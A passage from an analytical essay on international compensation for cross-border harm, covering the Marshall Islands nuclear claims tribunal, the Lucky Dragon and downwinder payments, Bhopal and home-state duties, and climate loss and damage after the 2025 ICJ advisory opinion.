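| Hardship | $34 million | $34 million |
| Total award | $385.9 million | $563.3 million |
| Paid by the tribunal, 2002–03 | $1.6 million | $2.3 million |

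Lum and colleagues thought the general method reasonable but the land figures too high. The rents in the sample largely reflected prices influenced by the Marshallese government, not a free market. The appraisers also assumed that the Bikinians had been absent continuously, although some had gone back, and that the owners would have saved all the rent, which increased the interest. A second firm used the same method for Bikini with fewer assumptions. The tribunal's estimate of past losses was 60 per cent higher than that firm's, and its estimate of future losses was almost three times as high.

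The clean-up figures depended on how much radiation was considered acceptable. The tribunal used a limit of 15 millirem a year, which the US Environmental Protection Agency recommends for contaminated sites in the United States but does not legally require. The United States government preferred 100 millirem and argued that the islands already met that limit. The Marshallese could cite guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency that a country's contamination abroad should be cleaned up at least as strictly as contamination at home. But the American sites where officials had agreed to the 15 millirem limit were not meant for housing or farming, so meeting it there required less work.

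These criticisms would matter more if the tribunal had paid a large part of its awards. Even if the awards to Bikini and Enewetak had been a quarter as large, its payments would have covered less than 2 per cent of them.

### Why the money ran out

Later decisions on Rongelap and Utrik took the total above $2 billion. The tribunal had run out of money by mid-2009, with more than $23 million in injury awards and $2.2 billion in property awards unpaid, according to BenarNews' *UN report highlights scars of US nuclear testing in Marshall Islands*. The tribunal had awarded a little over $90 million for injuries, so the injured received roughly three-quarters of what they were owed, a much larger share than the landowners received. However, the tribunal paid in instalments as money became available, and by the end of 2004 more than 40 per cent of the people with awards had died before receiving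 the full amount.

Bad investments were part of the reason the fund could not pay its awards in full. It lost 15 per cent of its value in 1987 and earned about $160 million in its first fifteen years, against a target of $270 million. But better returns would not have solved the problem, because after fifteen years the agreement reserved at least 75 per cent of the fund's yearly earnings for awards, or $13.5 million if the fund met its target. At that rate, paying the $2.2 billion in awards would have taken more than 160 years.

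The main reason was that the two governments fixed the sum before anyone had assessed the losses. The tribunal could decide what a claim was worth, but it had no jurisdiction over the United States and could not order it to pay. The United States therefore had no reason to dispute an excessive award, while the Marshall Islands government had a reason to welcome large awards as evidence that the settlement was inadequate. A former American attorney general, whom the Marshall Islands hired to examine the tribunal, concluded that it had been reasonably independent. Even so, the United States would probably have contested the figures more strongly if the awards had been binding on it.

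### Asking Congress for more

Article IX of the Section 177 Agreement provided one way to reopen the settlement. The Marshall Islands could ask Congress for more compensation if damage that nobody could reasonably have identified earlier came to light after 1986 and made the settlement "manifestly inadequate", but Congress did not have to agree.

In September 2000 the Marshall Islands submitted such a petition, asking for about $3.3 billion over fifty years. This covered the unpaid awards, $50 million for medical facilities and $45 million a year for health care. The petition cited the fund's poor returns, stricter views of safe exposure, and records declassified in the 1990s, which suggested that fallout had reached more atolls than the four covered by the settlement.

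In November 2004 the State Department rejected all of these grounds. It was surely right about the returns, since stock market losses are not a newly discovered injury. The declassified records are a stronger ground, because the Marshallese could not have considered fallout data that the United States had kept secret. But scientists disagree about what the records show. A survey that the Marshall Islands commissioned in 1994 found unsafe radiation levels on only a few northern atolls, and the Marshallese parliament rejected its findings. Congress has never acted on the petition.

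RNZ's *Nuclear Claims Tribunal awards compensation to Marshalls atoll* reported that the United States considers the compensation "full and final". The text of the agreement supports this, and a settlement would be worth little to the paying party if the other side could claim more whenever the money ran out. The United States also points to its payments outside the tribunal. Its estimates range from $531 million by 2004 to $850 million in a statement that OHCHR cites. Marshallese officials reply that much of the money went to American research into the effects of radiation and did not directly help the communities.

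Congress has sometimes chosen to pay more. In 1988 it provided $90 million for resettling Bikini, partly on condition that the Bikinians drop their appeal in the earlier litigation, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit in *Bikini v. United States* (1988).

### The suits by Bikini and Enewetak

The court dismissed the first suits in 1987, saying it was too early to judge whether the tribunal would provide adequate compensation. By 2006 it was fairly clear that the tribunal would not, and the peoples of Bikini and Enewetak sued again. They claimed that the United States had taken their land and then, by not funding the tribunal, had also taken the value of their claims.

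In January 2009, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit dismissed both cases in *People of Bikini v. United States*. The judges held that Congress can take away the courts' power to hear a claim, even a constitutional one, and had unambiguously done so here. They did not question the size of the awards or find that the islanders had received enough. The agreement left any shortfall to Congress. The court treated the question of whether the Marshall Islands could validly give up its people's claims as a political one that no judge could decide. The judges admitted that their sense of justice made it difficult to turn the case away.

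The islanders asked the Supreme Court to take the case. The U.S. Department of Justice opposed the request in its *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, and the Court declined in April 2010. The islanders had lost in 1987 because the alternative means of compensation was untested, and this second loss came after it had failed.

### The renewed Compact

The United States and the Marshall Islands signed new Compact agreements in 2023, after the nuclear legacy had repeatedly delayed the talks. The agreements took effect on 1 May 2024 and provide about $2.3 billion over twenty years, including $700 million for a trust fund. Phillip Muller, the chief Marshallese negotiator, wanted to "repurpose" this fund for people harmed by American nuclear or other military activities, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Formalizes Agreements With the Marshall Islands*.

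Some victims may receive money under the agreements, which leave the 1986 settlement unchanged and do not describe any payment as reparation. The agreements also set aside $5 million for a museum and research facility and $10 million to make documents about the tests easier to use. This arrangement suits both governments, because the Marshall Islands can say it has helped the victims and the United States can say it has not reopened the claims. But people with unpaid awards from the tribunal still have no way to enforce them.

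The Marshall Islands has also pursued the matter at the United Nations. According to Just Security's *A Human Rights Approach to Nuclear Regimes*, the United States acknowledged the islanders' hardship at the Human Rights Council in October 2024 but questioned the scientific and historical evidence in OHCHR's report. In March 2025 the Marshall Islands joined the South Pacific Nuclear Free Zone. The Council scheduled a debate on a further OHCHR report for 1 October 2026. It cannot order the United States to pay, though it can keep the claims in public view.

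### The *Lucky Dragon*

Castle Bravo also harmed people from a sovereign state, Japan. Ash fell on the Japanese tuna boat *Lucky Dragon No. 5* about 160 kilometres east of Bikini, outside the announced danger zone. All 23 crew members developed radiation sickness, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. Japanese inspectors found contaminated tuna on hundreds of other boats, and the price of fish collapsed.

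On 4 January 1955, less than a year after the test, the United States agreed to pay Japan $2 million ex gratia, without admitting liability. Japan accepted the money in full settlement of all claims arising from the 1954 tests and decided how to divide it. The Soviet Union also admitted no liability when it later made a payment over Cosmos 954.

The sum was worth 720 million yen. Each crew member received about 2 million yen, or some $5,500, and these payments made up about 6 per cent of the total. Most of the rest went to the tuna industry for lost catches and lower prices. Fishermen from the other boats received nothing for any harm to their health. Japan had stopped inspecting catches at the end of 1954, and few of these men knew how much radiation they had received.

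In 2016, 45 former fishermen and relatives, mostly from Kochi in western Japan, sued the Japanese government. They said it had hidden records of their exposure, which it released only in 2014. They could not realistically sue the United States, because Japan had settled their claims sixty years earlier. The Kochi District Court rejected the suit in 2018, and the Takamatsu appeal court did the same in 2019. Some of the group began new proceedings in 2020, seeking seamen's insurance benefits and compensation for the claims Japan had given up.

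Japan received compensation far sooner than the Marshallese did, probably because it was a sovereign ally whose public was furious about the tests. But the two governments settled before anyone could know which fishermen would fall ill years later, and the crews of boats other than the Lucky Dragon No. 5 had no share set aside for them.

### American downwinders

The United States has treated its own citizens differently from citizens of the Marshall Islands, whom the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990 excludes. Under the Act, people who lived downwind of the Nevada tests and developed certain cancers could receive $50,000 without proving that fallout was the cause. By September 2002, 4,945 of them had been paid in full.

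Marshallese claimants fared better than American downwinders in some respects. A Marshallese leukaemia patient was awarded $125,000, and even three-quarters of that was more than an American downwinder received. The tribunal also accepted residence anywhere in the country, while the American law required two years in particular counties, or a shorter stay in the summer of 1962. The greatest shortfall for the Marshallese was in compensation for land.

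The more important difference is that Congress provided more money when the American program ran short. After a 2000 amendment brought in many more American claims, Congress first voted whatever sums were necessary for the rest of the year, then guaranteed funding for ten years, up to yearly limits. The Act expired in June 2024, but Congress revived it in July 2025, doubled the payment to downwinders to $100,000 and extended it to more places, including New Mexico, the site of the first atomic bomb test in 1945. Claims are open until the end of 2027. American downwinders have no better proof than the Marshallese that fallout caused their cancers, but they can vote for members of Congress, who decide whether to fund compensation.

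## Bhopal and the duties of a multinational's home state

The 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, India, came from a plant run by an Indian company, just over half of which was owned by an American company. The United States was therefore the home state, meaning the state where a multinational's parent company is incorporated. The United States government had carried out the nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands itself, but it did not run the Bhopal plant. The case therefore raises the question of whether a home state has any duty to people whom the multinational harms abroad.

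### The leak

On the night of 2–3 December 1984, methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic gas used to make pesticides, escaped from Union Carbide India's plant in Bhopal. The wind carried it over the huts next to the site and into the most crowded parts of the city. Union Carbide Corporation of New York held 50.9 per cent of the Indian company's shares.

Nobody knows exactly how many people died at Bhopal. John Keenan, the federal judge in New York who handled the American lawsuits, cited estimates of up to 2,100 deaths and more than 200,000 injuries in *In Re Union Carbide Corp. Gas Plant Disaster* (1986). In 1988 the Indian government put the death toll at 2,660, and it later raised the figure to 5,295. Victims' groups give estimates several times higher because they count many more people who died of illness in later years.

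### From New York back to India

American lawyers filed the first suit within a week of the leak, and 144 more followed, on behalf of about 200,000 people. In March 1985 India passed a law that gave its government the sole right to represent the victims, in India and elsewhere, and to settle their claims. As with espousal, the government took control of the victims' claims. But India used this power to sue a company in an ordinary court, not to make a claim against the United States.

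India chose to sue in New York. Union Carbide asked Judge Keenan to dismiss the case under *forum non conveniens*, a doctrine that lets a court decline a case it has the power to hear when a court elsewhere is more convenient. The judge first asks whether the other court is adequate, then weighs the convenience of the parties and the public interest. The fact that the other country's law is less favourable to the victims carries little weight, unless that law would give them practically no remedy.

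India wanted the case heard in the United States, and Union Carbide wanted it heard in India. India's lawyers argued that Indian courts were too slow and gave victims too little access to a defendant's documents, and their expert pointed out that India had about a tenth as many judges per head as the United States. Union Carbide replied that Indian courts were capable of hearing the case. Judge Keenan agreed with the company and wrote that keeping the case would be "yet another example of imperialism". He accepted that Indian courts had long delays but expected India to make special arrangements for such an important case. He also noted that most of the witnesses and records were in India and that Indian agencies had regulated the plant.

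The American trial judge dismissed the Bhopal suit on three conditions. Union Carbide had to accept the jurisdiction of the Indian courts, pay any judgment that met minimal standards of due process, and disclose evidence under the broader American rules. In January 1987 the appeals court upheld the dismissal but kept only the first condition, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *In re Union Carbide Corp. Gas Plant Disaster at Bhopal, India* (1987). The appeals court thought New York law already made most foreign judgments enforceable, and that it was unfair to impose American disclosure rules on only one side.

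India then sued in Bhopal for about $3.3 billion. The case never reached trial. A dispute over interim payments went to India's Supreme Court, which encouraged the parties to settle, and in February 1989 Union Carbide agreed to pay $470 million, about 14 per cent of the claim. The settlement also ended all criminal proceedings, as UNEP records, though the court reversed that part in 1991.

The New York court's dismissal of the case had probably weakened India's bargaining position. The Supreme Court of India, in *Union of India & Ors. versus M/s. Union Carbide Corporation & Ors* (2023), recalled that the Indian subsidiary's assets were worth only about 1 billion rupees, or $63 million at the exchange rate of the settlement. India would have had to collect anything above that in American courts. Indian law imposed absolute liability for such accidents, and Union Carbide could have argued that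 a judgment on that basis denied it due process. Keenan's second condition would not have ruled out this argument, but it would have given India a promise of payment to rely on.

### How far $470 million went

The Supreme Court based the sum on rough estimates of how many people had died or been injured. The table shows the Court's allocations in dollars at the 1989 exchange rate. The amount for deaths is the remainder of a joint allocation for deaths and serious injuries.

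| Category | Cases assumed in 1989 | Allocation ($ million) | Average per case | India's later count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 3,000 | 44 | $14,600 | 5,295 |
| Most severe injuries | 2,000 | 50 | $25,000 | Fewer than assumed |
| Permanent disability | 30,000 | 157 | $5,200 | Fewer than assumed |
| Temporary disability | 20,000 | 63 | $3,100 | 35,455 |
| Minor injuries, lost belongings and livestock | 50,000 minor injuries | 141 | Not separable | 527,894 minor injuries |
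| Medical facilities | – | 16 | – | – |

The $470 million settlement averages about $4,500 for each of the roughly 105,000 victims estimated in 1989. India later counted nearly 570,000 people in the categories of deaths, temporary disabilities and minor injuries alone, which reduces the average to about $830.

Victims eventually received more rupees than these averages suggest. The fund grew through interest and the dollar's rise against the rupee, and it paid out more than 30 billion rupees, four times its original value. Some of that growth only made up for inflation.

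In 2010 India asked the Supreme Court to make Union Carbide and its successors pay another 78.4 billion rupees, about $950 million at the exchange rate DW's *India* used in 2023. Victims' groups joined the case, and The Open University's *Bhopal 2023* reports that intervenors thought the extra payment should be $8.1 billion.

In March 2023 five judges of the Supreme Court of India refused India's request to keep the settlement but increase the amount. They held that a settlement is valid unless fraud makes it void, and India had not alleged fraud. The judges also blamed India for some of the victims' difficulties. In 1991 the court had made the government responsible for any shortfall and told it to buy insurance for at least 100,000 people who might fall ill later. India never bought the policy, a failure the court called "gross negligence". India had also opposed earlier attempts by victims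 to reopen the settlement.

The ruling is persuasive about the settlement's finality but less so about whether the victims received enough. The judges relied on the fund having more than covered the awards, which it could easily do if the awards were low. They also noted that victims had received nearly six times what Indian road accident victims get. This is better evidence, although the comparison is only with other Indian awards. India had made the same mistake as the Marshall Islands by accepting a fixed sum before anyone had counted the injured.

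### What a claim against the United States would need

The plant, the gas and the victims at Bhopal were all in India, so India was both the state of origin and the state whose people were harmed. Money and a design had come from abroad, but the International Law Commission's articles on prevention and its principles on allocating loss do not cover the leak because the gas did not cross a border.

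Union Carbide's conduct was not attributable to the United States, which neither owned nor directed the company. India could still have argued that the United States was responsible for failing to control the company, but it would have needed to identify an international obligation to supervise American companies' subsidiaries abroad. In 1984, no treaty or settled custom clearly imposed one.

India would also have had to show that American officials knew, or ought to have known, of the danger. Union Carbide had some warning. Its employees had audited the plant's safety three times between 1979 and 1982, and its managers in the United States received reports on a leak that killed a worker in December 1981. Another leak in February 1982 put at least 25 people in hospital. But the company's knowledge does not establish that the American government knew, and the officials who investigated both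 accidents were Indian.

Finally, India would have had to prove that better American supervision would have prevented the disaster. The victims' lawyers said Union Carbide had designed the plant's basic process and its engineer had overseen the detailed design. The company said it had provided only a starting point, the Indian subsidiary had done most of the design work, and the last American employee had left in 1982. Keenan explicitly made no finding on liability, and the Indian case settled, so no court decided how much control the parent had.

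### Should a home state have duties?

One argument for home-state duties is that the home state is best placed to regulate the parent company. As majority shareholder, the parent can usually replace a subsidiary's directors and decide whether to pay for repairs. India could inspect the Bhopal plant, but it could not easily make managers in the United States hand over their files.

Another argument is that some of the profits go back to the home state, which can tax them. This is the only argument here that points towards payment from public funds, although whether profit alone creates a duty to pay is a separate philosophical question. At Bhopal the profits were also divided, because other investors owned nearly half the shares. The plant also made its pesticides at the Indian government's request.

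The argument based on better courts seems stronger. The parent's assets are usually in its home state, and American courts offered victims juries, broad access to documents, and lawyers who were paid only if they won. Without access to those courts, victims may be unable to collect from a multinational because of how it is structured. In *Government of India Curative Petition*, Dow, which bought Union Carbide in 2001, explains that it argued in the 2010 case that the Indian court had no jurisdiction over it because Dow did not do business directly in India.

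The sovereignty of the country where the plant operates counts against such duties. India had licensed the plant, limited the use of foreign consultants and insisted on Indian materials where possible. Keenan thought it would be "sadly paternalistic" for an American court to judge Indian safety rules. That concern is a good reason for the United States not to impose its own rules on factories in India, but a much weaker reason to turn away a case that India itself had brought to New York.

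Indian officials inspected the plant periodically, and if they missed obvious dangers, it seems unfair to make American taxpayers pay for their carelessness. But the officials' failure would not excuse the parent company if it had also been careless, and it should not count against the victims, who did not choose the inspectors.

Each side also accused the other of supporting a double standard. The victims' supporters said that an American company should not be allowed to treat Indian lives as worth less than American ones. Keenan replied that a poorer country might reasonably weigh the need for pesticides against the risks differently. His argument has some merit, but it assumes that India knowingly accepted the risk. If the parent company knew of a danger and did not tell Indian regulators, the regulators never had the chance to weigh it. A home state could require companies to disclose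 such dangers without deciding how much risk India should accept.

There is a fairly strong case for requiring a home state to regulate parent companies and open its courts to their victims. The case for making the state pay compensation is weaker, unless it contributed to the harm by neglecting one of those duties.

### The law since Bhopal

The law has become somewhat more willing to hold parent companies liable for harm abroad, but has moved much less towards making their home states pay compensation. The clearest statement of a home state's duties is General Comment 24, adopted in 2017 by the UN committee that monitors the treaty on economic, social and cultural rights. Under it, a state must take reasonable steps to prevent abuses abroad by companies based in its territory, and to provide redress, especially where victims have no effective remedy in the country where the harm happens.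 The state should also require those companies to do their best to ensure that their subsidiaries respect people's rights.

The committee did not treat a company's abuses as the state's own. A state breaches the treaty only if it fails to take reasonable measures that could have prevented a foreseeable violation. It can be in breach even if other causes contributed to the violation. This is essentially a due diligence rule, and it applies even if nothing physical crosses a border. The committee cited *Trail Smelter* in support, although fumes did cross a border in that case. General comments carry weight as interpretations but do not bind states, and the United States has never ratified the treaty.

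The UK Supreme Court has made it easier to sue parent companies. In *Vedanta* (2019), Zambian villagers said a copper mine had polluted their water, and sued both the mining company and its British parent. The court held that a parent may owe a duty of care to people near a subsidiary's site if the parent takes over, supervises or advises on the relevant operations, or publicly claims to supervise them. Owning the subsidiary does not in itself make the parent liable. In *Okpabi* (2021), the court allowed two Nigerian communities to pursue a claim against Shell's parent company over oil pollution. It criticised the lower courts for trying to settle the facts before the company had disclosed its internal documents.

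Neither ruling found the parent liable, since the court was deciding only whether the claims could proceed, but both would have helped the Bhopal victims. Union Carbide's audits and design work would have been evidence of supervision, and the company could not have ended the case early just by denying that it controlled the plant. In *Vedanta* the court also accepted that Zambia was the natural place for the trial. It let the case continue in England because the villagers would have struggled to pay for suitably experienced lawyers in Zambia, which created a real risk that they could not get substantial justice there. Keenan had set a harder test by asking whether India offered practically no remedy at all.

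The European Union went further in 2024 by adopting a directive on corporate due diligence, but later weakened it. The directive requires large companies to identify and address harm to people and the environment in their own operations, subsidiaries and supply chains. The original version also gave victims a common right to compensation across the EU, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre considered clearer for both companies and victims.

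In February 2026 the EU narrowed the directive to companies with more than 5,000 employees and a worldwide turnover above €1.5 billion. The directive also covers foreign companies that earn more than €1.5 billion within the EU, so a large American chemical company could still fall under it. According to the European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)* (2026), national law now governs liability, fines cannot exceed 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, and companies have until July 2029 to comply.

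The amendments also dropped a rule about which country's law applies, as EAPIL's *EP's First Reading on the Proposal to Amend the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive* (2025) notes. European courts normally apply the law of the place where the damage happened. The original directive would have required them to apply its liability rules even if that law was Indian, for example. Without that rule, victims may be able to sue in Europe but still have to rely on the law of the country where they were hurt.

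States have been negotiating a global treaty on business and human rights since 2014 and are not yet close to agreement. The twelfth session, held in Geneva in October 2026, produced only a new timetable, with the next draft due in February, according to the German newspaper taz's *Menschenrechte in der Wirtschaft*. Qatar and Saudi Arabia opposed explicit coverage of environmental damage. The United States has left the talks, and the EU comments without formally negotiating. States still disagree about whether victims may sue in the country where a company has its headquarters or only where the harm happened.

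## Climate loss and damage

At Trail and Bhopal, the source of the gas was known. Greenhouse gases from every country mix in the atmosphere and warm the whole planet, so nobody can trace a particular flood to one power station. Almost any state can argue that the flood would probably have happened without its emissions. Climate change is therefore a hard test of whether the law can make a state pay when many sources cause one harm.

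Climate negotiators use the term "loss and damage" for the harm that countries do not avoid by cutting emissions or adapting. States that suffer this harm have tried to establish a right to compensation from those responsible. They have also negotiated for a fund that other states contribute to without accepting liability.

### The 2025 advisory opinion

In 2019, 27 students at the University of the South Pacific in Fiji began campaigning to bring climate change before the International Court of Justice. Vanuatu's government took up the idea, and in March 2023 the UN General Assembly asked the Court what duties states have to protect the climate and what follows if they breach them. The Court issued its unanimous opinion on 23 July 2025 (United Nations, *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice*, 2025). The opinion does not bind states, but courts and governments are likely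 to treat it as authoritative.

Dunne, Gabbatiss and Lempriere report in *ICJ* (2025) that high emitters, including the United States, Britain and China, had argued that the climate treaties displaced the general rules of international law. Had the Court agreed, claims for compensation would have been almost hopeless, because those treaties contain no rules on compensating victims. The Court found no sign that governments had meant to exclude the ordinary law of state responsibility. It also held that the customary duty to prevent significant harm binds states outside the treaties. This matters for the United States, which President Trump ordered out of the 2015 Paris Agreement for a second time in 2025.

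The Court traced the duty of prevention back to *Trail Smelter* and *Corfu Channel* and applied it to the climate. Each of those cases involved one state's claim against another, whereas the danger from climate change comes from everyone's combined emissions. The Court held that a state can have a duty to help prevent such harm even if its own activities would be insignificant in isolation. Otherwise, each state could have escaped the duty by citing the emissions of all the others.

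The standard of care is still due diligence, but it is stringent because the danger is well established. A state must use all the means at its disposal to regulate public and private emitters. Failing to take appropriate action against emissions may be wrongful, although emitting greenhouse gases is not wrongful in itself. The Court's examples of such failures include subsidising fossil fuels and licensing companies to explore for them. Because the wrong is the state's own failure to regulate, a claimant need not attribute a company's conduct to the state.

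Under the opinion, a state that complies with the climate treaties will probably have met most of its customary duties as well, which gives many governments a defence. The Court also did not address compensation for harm from lawful acts, so the opinion gives a flooded island no claim against a state that emitted a great deal but took enough care.

### What a claimant would have to prove

The Court held that states owe these duties to the international community as a whole (*erga omnes*). Even a state that has suffered no harm can therefore demand that another state stop a breach and compensate the victims, though it cannot claim money for itself. This could help a small country that depends on a large emitter for aid and would rather not sue it. The Marshall Islands were in a similar position when they negotiated with the United States over the nuclear tests.

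The Court kept the causation test from Costa Rica's claim against Nicaragua, which requires a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the injury, but called the test flexible enough for climate change. It rejected some governments' argument that nobody could prove causation in a climate case, and others' argument that judges should presume it.

A claimant must show that climate change contributed to an event, such as a drought, and then how far the resulting damage can be attributed to a particular state. Scientists can often establish the first link. The Court left the second to be decided case by case and acknowledged that it is "more tenuous" than with local pollution. The judges applied the same test strictly in Costa Rica's case, going through individual invoices, so it is hard to say how much flexibility a claimant could count on.

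An injured state may sue one responsible state without suing the rest. The Court did not say how much that one state would owe. It recalled its ruling in the case between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda that a state does not escape reparation merely because other causes contributed to the damage. But it also quoted a passage from that ruling about allocating responsibility for part of an injury among several actors. The International Law Commission's commentary favours full compensation where two causes combine, as in *Corfu Channel*. With nearly 200 contributing states, a court would find it much harder to justify making one of them pay for all the damage, and a proportional share seems more likely.

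The Court observed that scientists can calculate each state's total contribution to emissions, past and present. This total does not determine the state's share of liability, because only some of those emissions will have resulted from a breach. The Court also did not decide when the duty began. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2025), governments disagreed at the hearings about when they knew enough about the effects of emissions to have a duty to prevent them. A late date would favour the countries that industrialised first.

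If a claimant proves its case but not the exact size of its loss, a court may, in exceptional cases, award a global sum within the range the evidence supports. Reparation could also include rebuilding infrastructure or restoring ecosystems.

Vanuatu responded to the opinion by announcing that it would take a resolution back to the General Assembly. A resolution can put political pressure on high emitters, but it cannot force them into court. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute between states only if both have consented to its jurisdiction, in a treaty or otherwise.

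### A Peruvian farmer and a German power company

The best-known attempt to collect a proportional share was a claim against a company, not a state. In 2015 Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide, sued the German power company RWE in its home city of Essen. He owns a house in Huaraz, Peru, below a glacial lake that has grown as the ice above it has melted. He argued that a flood from the lake threatened his house and that RWE should pay part of the cost of protecting it.

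The claimant calculated the payment by multiplying the cost of protection by RWE's share of all industrial greenhouse gas emissions. He put that share at 0.47 per cent and asked for about €17,000, which implies a total cost of about €3.6 million. A later estimate of 0.38 per cent would have reduced the payment to about €13,700.

This method spares each defendant from paying for harm caused by the others and the claimant from tracing particular gas molecules to a particular chimney. But the claimant must recover the rest of the loss from other emitters. To recover the full €3.6 million, Lliuya would have had to win against more than 200 companies of RWE's size.

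The court in Essen dismissed the claim in 2016. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm disagreed on the law and decided to hear evidence, and its judges travelled to Huaraz to see the lake. It dismissed the claim on 28 May 2025 because the danger to this house was too small. On the expert evidence, there was about a 1 per cent chance that floodwater would reach the house in the next thirty years, and even then it would probably be too shallow and slow to damage the building seriously.

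The Hamm court nevertheless accepted that a large emitter could be liable under German property law, which lets an owner require someone who threatens the property to remove the danger. Neither the distance between Germany and Peru nor the number of other emitters ruled out liability. If the emitter refused to act, a court could order it to pay a share of the cost that matched its share of emissions, even before a flood happened.

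Other courts do not have to follow this reasoning, and the judges did not need it to decide the case. It also rests on German property law, which does not govern claims between states. Still, the reasoning is a considered answer to the objection that a small contributor to a global harm owes nothing. Lliuya's claim failed on the evidence about one house, so a claimant in greater danger might succeed.

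### Putting a price on one company's emissions

Lliuya sought the cost of preventing future damage, which engineers could estimate. Past losses from climate change are harder to value. *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, by Christopher Callahan and Justin Mankin (*Nature*, April 2025), proposes a method and estimates the economic losses from extreme heat that individual fossil fuel companies caused between 1991 and 2020.

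For each company, researchers ran a simple climate model with all historical emissions, and again without the emissions from that company's operations and products. The difference in warming was the company's contribution. They then estimated how much hotter this had made the five hottest days of the year in each region, and used the past relationship between extreme heat and economic growth to estimate how much income each region had lost.

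"Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability", published in Nature in 2025, concluded that the emissions of 111 companies had cost the world economy about $28 trillion through extreme heat. Its estimate for Chevron, the American oil company, ranged from $791 billion to $3.6 trillion. Damage from floods, storms and rising seas would add to these figures.

Critics of this kind of calculation object to charging producers for fuel that their customers chose to burn. If one court charges a coal company for the coal it sold and another charges a power company for burning it, victims could be paid twice for the same tonne. This objection is serious, but courts could address it by agreeing on a rule or taking earlier payments into account. The study also did not subtract the fuel's large benefits. This objection is weaker against people who lost more than they gained, because a factory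 must normally pay for a neighbour's ruined crops even if its products are useful.

The more troubling objection concerns the link between heat and growth. Economists disagree about how long a hot year depresses an economy, and small changes in the data can alter the result substantially. Another prominent estimate of climate damage, also published in *Nature*, was retracted in December 2025 after critics found that faulty figures from Uzbekistan had distorted the results.

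The upper estimate for Chevron is more than four times the lower one. A claim could still succeed despite that uncertainty, because the International Court of Justice allows a global sum within the range of the evidence, and a cautious judge could award an amount near the lower estimate. But such studies establish only that emissions caused a loss. A claimant against a state would still have to show which emissions resulted from a failure of due diligence.

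### A fund without liability

Governments had begun to build a payment system that avoided these questions long before the Court gave its opinion. Article 8 of the Paris Agreement, adopted in 2015, encourages states to cooperate over loss and damage. The United States and other large historical emitters wanted to ensure that this would not expose them to claims, so the decision that adopted the agreement states that Article 8 "does not involve or provide a basis for any liability or compensation".

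Developing countries kept pressing for money, and in 2022 governments agreed to create a Fund for responding to Loss and Damage. Applicant countries do not have to show that anyone broke the law. Developing countries have most of the seats on the fund's board, and the World Bank hosts its secretariat. All contributions are voluntary. Climate Funds Update (2026) notes that the 2023 decision to put the fund into operation drew about $661 million in initial pledges but included no agreement on how to keep it adequately funded.

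By March 2026, 27 countries had pledged $822 million to the loss and damage fund, according to Hindustan Times. The United Arab Emirates pledged the most, $100 million, followed by Germany with $98.4 million. The charity ActionAid USA estimated that the fund had received less than $500 million by July (Dawn, 2026). Campaigners in the same report put the need at $400 billion a year, roughly 500 times the total pledged.

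The fund announced that 119 countries submitted 176 requests totalling about $2.8 billion when it first invited applications (FRLD, 2026). Each country could ask for between $5 million and $20 million per project. In July 2026 the board raised the money available for this start-up phase from $250 million to $342 million, which would cover only 12 per cent of the amount requested. At least half of the money is reserved for small island states and the least developed countries.

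Projects in Jamaica, Ivory Coast, Nigeria and Haiti were ready for a decision at that meeting. They would have cost $77.4 million, plus $6 million in fees, according to Third World Network (2026), an advocacy group. The board postponed its decisions until its December 2026 meeting in Manila so that it could look at more of the applications first. Philstar's *After Nepal floods, loss and damage fund seeks way forward* (2026) reported that the fund had still not paid out any money by November, four years after governments agreed to create it.

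### The provisional grant to Nepal

In August 2026, floods along the Bhote Koshi River in Nepal killed at least 1,000 people and left more than 5,000 missing. Nepal asked the UN climate disaster fund for help on 31 August. On 22 October, the fund's board held its first extraordinary meeting and provisionally set aside $20 million for Nepal over four years, plus $1.6 million in fees. The Jamaica Observer's *UN climate disaster fund moves to provide US$20 million aid for Nepal* (2026) noted that this was the first time the fund had earmarked money for any country.

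Early estimates put the cost of the floods at about $2.56 billion, so the grant would cover about 0.8 per cent of that. Nepal must still make a formal application, which the board planned to consider in December. Georg Børsting, one of the fund's two chairs, did not think the decision had set a precedent for responding quickly. The other chair, Camila Minerva Rodriguez Tavarez, said that the fund does not provide emergency aid.

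Developing countries tried to change this at the UN climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, in November. They wanted the fund to develop a rapid payment procedure, and the least developed countries wanted the text to call on developed countries for substantial and predictable contributions. The EU objected that singling out rapid payment would micromanage the fund's board. According to *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance* (Hong, 2026), the final text includes neither demand. It only encourages the board to learn from its response to Nepal.

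### What vulnerable states gained and gave up

A rough calculation shows how the two routes might compare for Nepal. Suppose Nepal sued a state that had produced 1 per cent of global emissions, and the court used proportional shares. Suppose also that climate change had caused half the damage, and that a quarter of the defendant's emissions resulted from its failure to take enough care. These proportions are invented, but a court would need figures of this kind.

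| Step | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the floods | Early estimate | $2.56 billion |
| Damage caused by climate change | One half | $1.28 billion |
| Defendant's share of emissions | 1 per cent | $12.8 million |
| Emissions resulting from its breach | One quarter | $3.2 million |

On these assumptions, Nepal would have to win against states that together produced more than 6 per cent of global emissions to match the fund's $20 million. The United States alone has produced far more than that, so a successful claim against the largest emitters could be worth many times the grant. But Nepal would need a court with jurisdiction over them and proof of both breach and causation. The claim would also probably take years, as did Lliuya's suit, which recovered nothing after almost ten years.

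The fund spares poor countries all of this, but it gives them no right to be paid. If donors contribute little, a country with a perfect application may get nothing. Contributions do not depend on how much a state has emitted or whether it has broken the law, so the fund gives governments little financial reason to cut emissions. A rule of proportional shares would give them a financial reason, because each extra tonne could add to what they owed.

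The International Court's opinion shows that vulnerable states gave up much less in 2015 than it seemed. At the time, it was reasonable to think they had traded away their claims for a promise of cooperation. The 2015 decision stops them from using Article 8 as the basis for a claim, but it leaves the general law of state responsibility intact. Several states had declared this when they joined the climate treaties. A state that has paid into the fund can therefore still face a claim for a breach.

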